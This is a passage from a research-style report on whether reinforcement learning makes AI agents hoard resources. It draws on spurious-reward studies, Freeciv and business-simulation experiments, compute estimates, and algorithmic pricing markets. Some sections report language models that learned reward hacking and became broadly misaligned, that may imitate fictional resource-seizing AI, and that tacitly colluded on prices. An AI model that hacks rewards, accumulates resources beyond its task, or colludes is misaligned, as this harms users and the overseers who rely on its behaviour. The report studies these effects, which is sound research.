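where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. Training makes the actions in a game more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If the model fills the order in five of a group of eight games in the coin economy, each success gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. If it fills the order in only one, that game gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If it succeeds in all eight or fails in all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

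Once the model fills the order in 99% of its games, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, so learning nearly stops and any remaining surplus buying persists. More games will not remove it, because if the model fills all eight orders in a group, every game gets the same reward, even if the model hoarded in four of them.

Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO also gives every token, or small piece of text, the same advantage as the whole response. So in a winning game, the decision to buy a useless second machine gets as much credit as the decision to buy the necessary first one.

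One study that Gupta and Joshi survey tested flawed reward checks that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. The damage to accuracy followed the feature's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A surplus purchase that the reward accidentally favours should follow the same rule, so a small bonus for a purchase the model already makes often could matter more than a large bonus for one it rarely makes.

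### Random rewards that improved a model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training can improve a language model even when the reward is a coin toss. This is unexpected because good and bad answers then get the same advantage on average. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

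Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. When every reward was zero, nothing changed, as the GRPO formula implies. The researchers tried the same rewards on Llama, a model family from Meta, and on OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Rewarding correct answers helped OLMo2 considerably, but spurious rewards helped both families little or not at all and sometimes made them worse.

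Part of the improvement came from a habit that Qwen2.5-Math already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then made the model begin every answer by saying that it would use Python, and its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same change lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not learned to use code well, by 21.6 points.

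Some of the reported gain may appear only because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and several similar ones understated how well the untrained models could do. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work, puts the untrained model's score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that higher starting score, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14. Shao and colleagues also found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant filler text could raise its score. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to answer in a way that a better prompt would also have produced.

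### Why did random rewards work?

Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards might favour whatever the model already tends to write because of clipping, a detail of GRPO that limits how much an update can gain by making a token more probable. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% probability can rise by 10 percentage points before further increases stop counting, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this as its main explanation. In their experiments, the increase in code appeared with clipping but not without it over 650 steps. However, results from further runs without clipping went up or down by chance, which makes the test rather weak.

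Chen and colleagues derived limits on the effect of clipping and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They argue that it mainly makes the model more deterministic, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. They propose that the model's strength matters instead, because a random reward does harm when it rewards a wrong answer, and a strong model gives fewer wrong answers. They also report gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba family. The Llama gains conflict with what Shao and colleagues found, though Chen and colleagues included models trained to imitate stronger ones, which may explain some of the difference.

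A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the pretraining text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably memorised them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that training with spurious rewards made memorised answers more likely, even as the model got worse at predicting the text of the questions. They could strengthen or suppress the effect by rescaling particular neurons. Llama and OLMo showed no sign of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math improved only slightly on LiveMathBench, a test without leaked questions.

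Yan and colleagues make a good case for contamination in that model and on those tests, but contamination is unlikely to explain all the gains. The small gain on LiveMathBench came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues think better formatting and existing skills may explain it.

The range of training prompts seems to matter too. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math on a narrow set of maths prompts and reproduced the improvement. When they trained the model on a broad set of 10,000 conversations instead, it improved very little on one maths test and got worse on another. When they trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, its answers became slightly more predictable, but its score on school-level maths fell from 86% to about 32%. The other skills they tested barely changed. Random rewards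 on a narrow task can evidently reinforce either good or bad habits.

The best-controlled comparison is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used two checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same OLMo-2 model. One was saved at the end of the main pretraining, and the other after 5 billion more tokens of curated text with more task-focused material. The researchers saved a set of answers from each checkpoint, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

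| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

In each row, the two checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the strength of the model that produced the answers cannot explain the difference between the columns. Leaked test questions cannot easily explain it either, because the researchers generated the arithmetic problems themselves. Something in the later checkpoint made it respond differently to the same training.

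Results varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. The later checkpoint started at 13.5%, and one run on the earlier checkpoint's answers reached 80%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. In a separate experiment on twelve checkpoints from the later training stage, average gains under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues have shown that the starting model matters, but they have not identified which property is responsible. They acknowledge that the models may only be learning a better way to turn existing knowledge into answers.

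### From mathematics to hoarding

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and those studies did not measure greed. The evidence therefore doesn't justify concluding that random rewards make language models hoard, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons of a model's behaviour before and after training. If a language model buys more surplus machines after training, the training may have caused the increase even if the reward didn't favour it. A control with an uninformative reward is therefore at least as important for a language model as for a from-scratch agent.

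Measuring the habit before training helps, but it may not predict the effect of training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After training with the same correct reward, the best run from one solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%. Two models that buy the second machine equally often could respond just as differently to the order reward. The exponential formula describes the ideal end point of training, but a real update changes shared weights, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

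The choice of model can also mislead. Random rewards improved reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math but not in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, so a researcher who had studied only one of them would have drawn a conclusion that does not hold for the other. Shao and colleagues recommend checking results on several model families, and an experiment on hoarding needs the same check.

### Where a hoarding habit could come from

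A trained language model that keeps buying machines after it has covered its order may do so because of the reward. If so, the buying should change when the researcher changes the reward and keeps the starting model fixed.

Acquisitive behaviour may also come from strategies that the model learned from text. Reinvesting early and keeping a reserve are sensible in most businesses and strategy games, so the model may do both in an economy where they are pointless. This behaviour would be acquisitive by the definition used here, but the reward would not have created it.

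Language models do seem to bring a related habit to Freeciv. Liu and colleagues showed six models pairs of positions and asked which would lead to the better final score. The models chose correctly 77% to 82% of the time when the position with the higher current score also turned out better, but only 26% to 34% of the time when the current score was misleading, so they were mostly following the current score. A warning that scores can mislead barely helped the strongest models. The researchers also trained a smaller model on the outcomes of replayed games, and it got 77.5% of the misleading pairs right.

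A model that treats a bigger number as a better position might prefer finishing with 165 coins instead of 120. But these models were judging positions, not playing, and they may have picked the most obvious cue in the text. A researcher could test whether a model is reusing business strategy from pretraining by describing the same economy in neutral words, with tokens and converters instead of coins and machines. If surplus buying falls sharply, the business vocabulary was probably prompting it.

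An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that such wording can matter during training too. They replaced maths questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, one run's score on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model already knew.

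The third candidate is imitation of stories about AI. Novels, films and essays describe machines that seize resources, and a language model may imitate those machines if something in training suggests that role. An agent doing this should hoard more when the prompt describes it as an AI system than when the prompt describes it as a shopkeeper. It might also seek computing power or access in particular, and misbehave in ways unrelated to the economy.

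None of the studies found for this report tested how pretraining changes the effect of a reward on hoarding, but there is evidence that a narrow reward can bring out a broader character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became misaligned in other areas after reinforcement learning rewarded them for inaccurate answers in narrow subjects. Because a reward contains very little information, the researchers suggest that training may have activated a representation the model already had. The effect was much stronger in models without safety training, which also suggests that it depends on the starting model.

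Anthropic's study of reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task, gives a more direct reason to take imitation seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack and then trained it in coding environments, where it learned to hack and also became misaligned more generally. When they presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment disappeared. The change of wording altered what the model learned from being rewarded for hacking, an effect that a from-scratch agent could not show.

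The wider change does not always happen. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to reward hack frequently through reinforcement learning alone but did not become broadly misaligned. They seemed to learn to seek apparent success, mostly on tasks like those in training. Hoarding learned from a reward could stay similarly narrow. The most direct way to test the influence of stories would be to alter the pretraining text. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that the composition of that text affects later misalignment.

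Pretraining text and the reward can also work together. Suppose business text leads a model to hoard 5% of the time, and a reward that accidentally favours hoarding raises this to 28%. Without the text, the reward would have had no habit to strengthen. A researcher could measure the reward's contribution by training the same model with different rewards, but measuring the text's contribution would require starting models pretrained on different text.

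## What does each kind of agent cost to train over a long horizon?

Comparing rewards takes many training runs, and the cost of each run limits how many a researcher can afford. A small from-scratch agent can finish a run in minutes on a single gaming graphics card. A language model needs far more computation for each decision, but it can train on far fewer games because it can already play a little when training begins.

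### Fast simulators

For a long time, running the game was the slow part of training a from-scratch agent. The game ran on an ordinary processor, while the agent's network ran on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports that standard training programs managed hundreds to thousands of steps per second and kept modern GPUs only 5% to 20% busy. Suarez measured 320 steps per second on one processor core for Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax-Classic is based. At that speed, a billion steps would take 36 days.

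*Craftax* (2024) introduced a game built to run many copies at once on a GPU. With this kind of design, experiments that used to take days on a large computing cluster can finish in minutes on one GPU.

Speeds have risen a good deal since then. The table combines figures from Suarez, PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026).

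| Training task | Steps per second on one GPU | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| PufferLib 2.0's own games | 300,000 to 1.2 million | 14 to 56 minutes |
| Arcade games in PufferLib 3.0 | 2 to 4 million | 4 to 8 minutes |
| Driving in PufferDrive 2.0 | 300,000 | 56 minutes |
| Pong, rewritten to run on the GPU | 35.5 million | 28 seconds |

PufferAI sells reinforcement-learning services, so it has an incentive to report impressive numbers. However, *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* lists 2.4 million steps per second for PufferLib's training on Pong, consistent with the company's claim. The networks are tiny, with about 150,000 to 2 million weights.

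Neural MMO 3 is the closest of these games to an economy, with hundreds or thousands of agents that forage, fight, collect items and trade. Suarez describes a 640-billion-step run that took 3 days and 8 hours on six RTX 4090 gaming cards, or 480 GPU-hours. That is a large experiment for from-scratch agents, but a university group could afford it.

Tuning adds to the compute needed. Before version 3.0, PufferAI ran about 200 experiments on each game to find good settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. PufferAI's current documentation describes a search over settings, not a single run, as the basic unit of computation. Such a search tends to pick settings that did well because of a lucky seed. A researcher should therefore fix the settings first, then run the comparison with new seeds and the same settings in every reward arm.

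A fast simulator also doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover anything interesting. The full version of Craftax has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, and a game can last thousands of steps. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent to date averaged only 18% of the maximum reward.

Suppose an agent chooses at random among 17 actions, as in Craftax-Classic, and gets a reward only after one particular sequence of five. It will need about 1.4 million attempts, or 7 million steps, which take 7 seconds at a million steps per second. A ten-action sequence would take about 20 trillion steps, or 233 days. Rewards are easier to find in real games because many sequences work and some give rewards along the way. Still, a simulator a thousand times faster would let a random agent find sequences only two or three actions longer in the same time.

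### The bill for a language model

The Freeciv study by Liu and colleagues gives a good idea of how much play a language model needs. The agent, Qwen3-8B, controlled one of four civilisations on a 1,000-tile map, and the game's built-in computer players ran the others. The model saw only the territory its units and cities had explored. It chose what its cities produced, what to research and where its units went.

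A full run consisted of 3,072 games, 768 in each of four phases. The phases covered the last 20, 40, 80 and all 120 turns, so a run had at most 768 × (20 + 40 + 80 + 120), or about 200,000 turns.

Training tripled the average full-game score and cut the share of games in which the agent's civilisation was destroyed from 30% to about 4%. Without training, the best of five prompting methods raised the model's score from 7.4 to 13.2, although the game interface rejected 42% of the resulting decisions.

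Liu and colleagues do not report their hardware or their GPU hours, so what follows is a rough estimate. Suppose the agent makes 10 decisions per turn and handles 1,000 tokens of text for each. A run then involves about 2 billion tokens. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and another six to learn from it. With 8 billion weights, the total is

$$8 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{9}) \approx 1.3\times10^{20}$$

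operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 180 hours. Twice as much text per decision would double the figure, and it leaves out the time that Freeciv itself needs.

Testing takes additional compute. Liu and colleagues played 360 test games before and after each phase, for a total of about 187,000 turns, nearly as many as in training. Each test turn takes less compute than a training turn because the model doesn't learn from it.

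Under the same assumptions, the language model uses about 4 million times as much arithmetic per decision as a from-scratch network with 2 million weights. The language model has 4,000 times as many weights and applies them to 1,000 tokens, whereas the small network processes its observation in one pass.

### What a model can do before training

In return, the researcher gets an agent that has already learned roughly what a city is for. A from-scratch agent would have to learn settling, research and defence by trial and error, and 3,072 games would probably not be enough.

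Language models' ability before fine-tuning varies a lot with the model and the task. *EcoGym* tested models with no extra training for the task in three simulated businesses for up to 365 days. In the vending business, Gemini-3-Pro finished with an average net worth of 11,272 and GLM-5 with 933. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of only 242 in freelancing, with a standard deviation of 374 over three runs, but it came first at running a content platform, with an average of 1,595 daily users. Three human experts averaged 1,404 on the content platform task after 15 minutes of practice.

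No model was best at all three businesses, and some agents failed before the year ended. Newer models, or the same models with better tools, may well do better. When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Pro a memory of past episodes, its average net worth in vending rose to 18,939.

An experiment on acquisitiveness needs a starting model good enough to reach a surplus. An agent whose business fails in the second month never gets the chance to keep gathering after it has enough. If reinforcement learning then makes the agent competent, it may show surplus buying for the first time only because it now survives long enough. The test position in the coin economy avoids this problem too.

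### Scoreboard traps

A dense reward for visible progress can make a long game easier to learn, but Liu and colleagues show why it can go wrong.

The researchers call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap when the one with the higher current score leads to the lower final score. To find traps in Freeciv, they had the built-in players play each position to the end eight times and averaged the results. They kept only pairs whose outcomes clearly differed, and 26% of these were traps. Across eight strategy games, the share ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello.

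In Freeciv, traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Lucky maps do not explain all the traps. In comparisons between games that began from the same saved position with the same opponents, 18% to 23% of pairs up to turn 69 were still traps.

Investment is one cause. Under the rules used in the main experiments, building a unit of Settlers removes two citizens from a city. Citizens count towards the score, so a player has to give up some score before founding a new city.

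The coin economy has the same problem. An agent that never buys a machine has 10 + t coins at step t, while an agent that buys one at the start has 2t. At step 5 the first agent has 15 coins and the second has 10. The second catches up at step 10 and goes on to fill the order, which the first never does. A researcher who compared coin holdings at step 5 would wrongly identify the first agent as the successful accumulator.

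Liu and colleagues tried three rewards: the final score, the current score, and the output of a judge, the model they had trained on replayed games to compare positions. The table shows the average gain in each phase over three seeds.

| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 turns | Last 80 turns | All 120 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Current score | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
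| Judge's prediction | 0.6 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

The current score was a poor guide in the 80-turn phase that begins at turn 40, when traps are still common. It did better over the full game, because early scores track growth and the judge could not yet distinguish good positions from bad ones. Mixed rewards, which switched to the judge around turn 35, gained about 5.2 points in the 80-turn phase.

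The agent trained with the judge may have gained so much in the 80-turn phase partly because it was catching up. Each agent continued from its own earlier phases, and the judge's agent had improved less in those than the final-score agent. The finished agents also had similar final scores, averaging 23.2 with the final-score reward, 23.3 with the current score, 21.3 with the judge, and 22.4 and 23.4 with the two mixtures. Traps clearly slowed learning in one phase, but there is little evidence that they made the finished agent worse.

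A reward for visible wealth may therefore produce an agent that keeps its coins and avoids investing, rather than one that builds up wealth in the long run. The coins arm described earlier rewards coins only at step 60. Rewarding the coins in hand at each step could have a different effect.

Using a language model as a judge can introduce the same problem unnoticed. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of their judge on the same pairs of positions, labelling the pairs by replayed outcomes for one copy and by GPT-5.6's preferences for the other. The copy trained on outcomes ranked 61% of trap pairs correctly, compared with 39% for the copy trained on GPT-5.6's preferences. A researcher who asks a language model to score an agent's economic progress may unintentionally create a reward that favours visible wealth.

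### Discounting

The discount factor γ also affects how strongly a reward favours investment. From-scratch agents usually train with γ a little below 1, and *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* uses 0.99. Most language-model training does not discount rewards. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that γ is commonly 1 because a response has a finite length, so its rewards cannot add up to infinity. Liu and colleagues also set γ to 1.

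*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how discounting affects language-model agents. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 were trained to complete tasks in simulated apps, with three runs per setting. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, with the largest gain in the largest model.

Their explanation is that discounting acts as a "length tax". When two attempts both succeed, the early decisions in the longer one get less credit, so training favours short attempts even when a task needs many steps. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than under ordinary GRPO, and performance dropped mainly on the medium and hard tasks. Some methods still discount by default, including GiGPO, which Ma and colleagues used for comparison.

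In the coin economy, suppose the reward at each step is the change in the agent's coins. Buying a machine costs 10 immediately and earns 1 at every later step. With γ at 0.9, those later coins are worth at most

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \cdots = 9$$

so the agent should never buy a machine. With γ at 0.99 or 1, it should keep buying until step 49. The same payment for wealth can produce a miser or an empire builder.

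Discounting can also give the agent a reason to gather when the task doesn't. Suppose the agent may deliver the 90 coins as soon as it has them, and its only reward is 1 on delivery. With one machine, it can deliver at step 45. If it buys a second machine at step 5, it can deliver at step 35. Both plans are worth 1 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.99, the plan with one machine is worth 0.64 and the plan with two is worth 0.70, so the agent does better by buying the second machine.

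If researchers gave this economy to both kinds of agent, each with its usual settings, only the from-scratch agent would therefore have a reason to buy the second machine. Either a fixed delivery date or γ = 1 for both agents removes this difference in incentives.

### How many runs does a claim need?

The usual approximation for the number of training seeds in each arm is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

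where d is the true difference between two arms divided by the standard deviation between seeds. With that many seeds, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Turned around, n seeds per arm can detect a difference of about 4/√n standard deviations.

| Seeds per arm | Smallest difference likely to be detected, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
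| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

The figure for three seeds holds only if the researcher already knows the standard deviation. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same six runs would need a larger difference, about 3 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues used three seeds per arm, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. In the full-game phase, the three runs rewarded with the current score gained 5.8, 6.3 and 2.5 points. On average, they gained 2.0 points more than the final-score runs, but the typical standard deviation between seeds is about 2.4. With three seeds per arm, only a difference of about 5.6 points or more could be detected reliably. If the true difference is 2.0, detecting it would take about 24 seeds per arm.

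One comparison is clearer in the 80-turn phase, where the judge beat the current score by 8.1 points, or about 3.5 standard deviations. The judge's lead over the final score was 3.9 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small to establish with three seeds. The judge led in all three, but that would happen one time in eight if the two rewards were equally good.

Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. With the final-score reward, the gains in the 40-turn phase were 7.2, 7.0 and 7.1. A researcher planning the next experiment from those numbers would conclude that a couple of seeds are enough, but the gains vary more in the full game.

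The next table combines these numbers with the resources needed for a run, for an experiment with three arms, such as order, coins and sham. The from-scratch column assumes a billion steps at a million steps per second, which is generous for a game as simple as the coin economy. The Freeciv column uses the estimate of 180 hours. The last column assumes Qwen3-8B plays 3,072 games of the coin economy, with 60 decisions per game and 200 tokens per decision.

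| GPU-hours | From-scratch agent | Language model in Freeciv | Language model in the coin economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.3 | 180 | 3 |
| 3 seeds per arm (9 runs) | 2.5 | 1,600 | 30 |
| 16 seeds per arm (48 runs) | 13 | 8,600 | 160 |

The language-model figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The hours are for a data-centre GPU, which costs more than a gaming card. These figures also cover only one pretrained model, and repeating the experiment on a second model family, as Shao and colleagues recommend, would roughly double them.

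Language models are sometimes cheap enough for a properly repeated experiment. Most of the cost in Freeciv comes from long games and long descriptions of the world, and the coin economy has neither. Many research groups could afford sixteen seeds per arm there. But a 60-step game with one kind of machine gives a language model few ways to accumulate anything, and an economy rich enough to offer more would bring back much of the cost.

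## What happened when the same problem was given to both kinds of agent?

Researchers have given both kinds of agent the same pricing problem, and in one experiment the two kinds competed with each other. Researchers have also given both kinds a shared resource that runs out if its users take too much. The language models in these studies received no reinforcement learning on either task and played from a description in a prompt, so they are not fine-tuned language models in the sense used so far.

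### A market with two sellers

The pricing studies use variants of one simple market, which Calvano and colleagues made well known in 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products, and each sets a price every round without knowing what the other is about to charge. A unit costs 1 to make. With 100 potential customers, the number of units that seller 1 sells is

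$$Q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A lower price takes customers from the rival and also attracts some who would otherwise buy nothing.

The competitive price is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The formula gives these profits per round:

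| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Both sellers do well at 1.92, but each could gain 7.3 in a single round by undercutting the other. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, the undercutter would lose 11.5 in every later round. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, here written δ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the lowest δ at which two sellers can keep prices high:

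$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{D - C}{D - N}$$

D is the profit from undercutting, C is the profit when both prices stay high, and N is the competitive profit. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 7.3/18.8, or about 0.39. A seller with δ = 0.95 should keep its price high if it expects punishment for a cut, while a seller with δ = 0 should always undercut. Economists call keeping prices high in this way without an agreement tacit collusion.

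Charging a high price is not acquisitive behaviour as defined here, because these sellers are supposed to maximise profit. The market is still a useful comparison, because researchers know the competitive price and can measure how far each kind of agent departs from it.

### How Q-learners came to charge more

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the oldest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of how much future profit each price will bring in each situation. If a situation is the pair of prices from the last round and there are 20 possible prices, the table has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 entries. A Q-learner has no neural network, but like other from-scratch agents, it learns only from its environment.

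After each round the seller updates one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here s is the old situation, p the price the seller chose, π the profit it earned and s′ the new situation. With α at 0.15, the value Keppo and colleagues used, the new estimate is 85% of the old one plus 15% of the value calculated from the latest round. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random. In Keppo and colleagues' version, the chance of a random price falls from 67% at round 100 to 2% at round 1,000.

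Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of Q-learners came to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they could communicate only through prices. The high price alone doesn't show that the sellers deter each other from undercutting. Researchers can test for that by taking over a trained seller, forcing it to cut its price for one round, and then letting both sellers carry on as before. If the rival responds with low prices for a while and both then return to the old level, the rival's strategy punishes price cuts. The strategies that Calvano and colleagues found resemble this. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes them as schemes whose punishments fade over several periods.

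*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reviews the dispute over how far this result extends. Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough during training, and Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depended on details of the updating rule. Lambin found that prices could end above the competitive level even when the Q-learners had no memory of past prices. Sellers without that memory cannot punish a price cut, so something other than punishment must have kept those prices up.

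Research on another algorithm suggests a possible explanation. Hansen and colleagues studied sellers that use Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a method that favours prices that have done well or that the seller has rarely tried. When profits contained little noise, the sellers' experiments became correlated. If two sellers always happen to try the same price at the same time, each sees a profit of 33.7 at 1.92 and 22.2 at 1.47, and neither discovers the 41.0 it could earn by undercutting. Both settle on the high price without any threat of punishment. If something similar happens with Q-learners, it would help explain why more random exploration ends the effect, since random prices would break the correlation.

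Bichler and colleagues also ran their own experiments with several algorithms that learn from the profit at the price they chose. Most converged to the competitive price. High prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB or Q-learning. When the researchers mixed algorithms, prices quickly became competitive. The reward alone therefore does not explain the high prices, because all these sellers were maximising profit in the same market, and whether they colluded depended on the choice of algorithm and the amount of exploration.

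### The same market with language models

Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of each firm. Each agent knew its production cost and had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but it did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program. In every round, its prompt contained up to 100 rounds of market history and its own notes from the previous round. They did 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of two prompt versions, and both firms in a run used the same version.

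The two versions differed only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. The first version told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive options and stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, which is 15% above the competitive level. With the first, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

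The reminder about undercutting repeated information the model already had. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes all 20 times. The wording seems to have changed how the agents used that information.

The researchers then tested whether concern about price wars kept the agents from cutting prices. They reset saved games to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its next price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. The agent's written plans therefore influence its prices, although 0.039 is less than a tenth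 of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each seller's price responded to prices in the previous round. Under the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the seller cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. Because each seller's price also depends on its own previous price, the response to a permanent cut builds up to about 2 cents.

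That is too little to deter undercutting. If one seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, a response of this size would lower the other's price only to about 1.87. The first seller would then earn 39.0 per round, up from 33.7. The regression averages over many small price movements, and agents may respond more sharply to a large cut. Still, the agents may keep prices high more because they expect price wars than because a rival would actually punish a cut.

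Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When one seller had the first prompt and the other had the second, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

The result has held up on newer models, though its size varies. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the sellers colluded less than GPT-4 had. Prices ended above the competitive price in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second, and the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive price.

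### A Q-learner against a language model

Keppo and colleagues made the two kinds of agent compete directly. Their language model was a downloadable 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They set its patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one meant to consider only the current round.

Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Pairs of patient language models reached that point every time, after 195 rounds on average.

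The researchers first trained two Q-learners against each other as sellers. Training ended when the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. They then paired one of the trained Q-learners with a patient language model. In the frozen condition, the Q-learner kept using its finished table. In the adaptive condition, it continued to learn during the game.

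| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient language model | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two impatient language models | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Patient language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient language model and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |

The mixed pairs never settled on a stable price. In one run the language model wrote that it was holding its price at 1.59 to encourage cooperation, while the frozen Q-learner kept switching between prices. The language model later lowered its price to 1.51 to match the Q-learner.

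The two Q-learner figures are not quite comparable with the others. Because prices never settled, Keppo and colleagues used the lower of the two final-round prices, which makes collusion look weaker than averaging them would. They class the adaptive pair as showing little collusion, but its 8% is close to the 10% for the patient and impatient language models, which they class as medium. The frozen pair is a clearer example of little collusion.

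Keppo and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. That is plausible, but the Q-learner may also have had trouble because its rival was new to it. It had trained only against another Q-learner, and the language model probably produced price pairs that had been rare late in that training, so the table's estimates for those pairs could be poor. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion between trained algorithms broke down outside their training environment.

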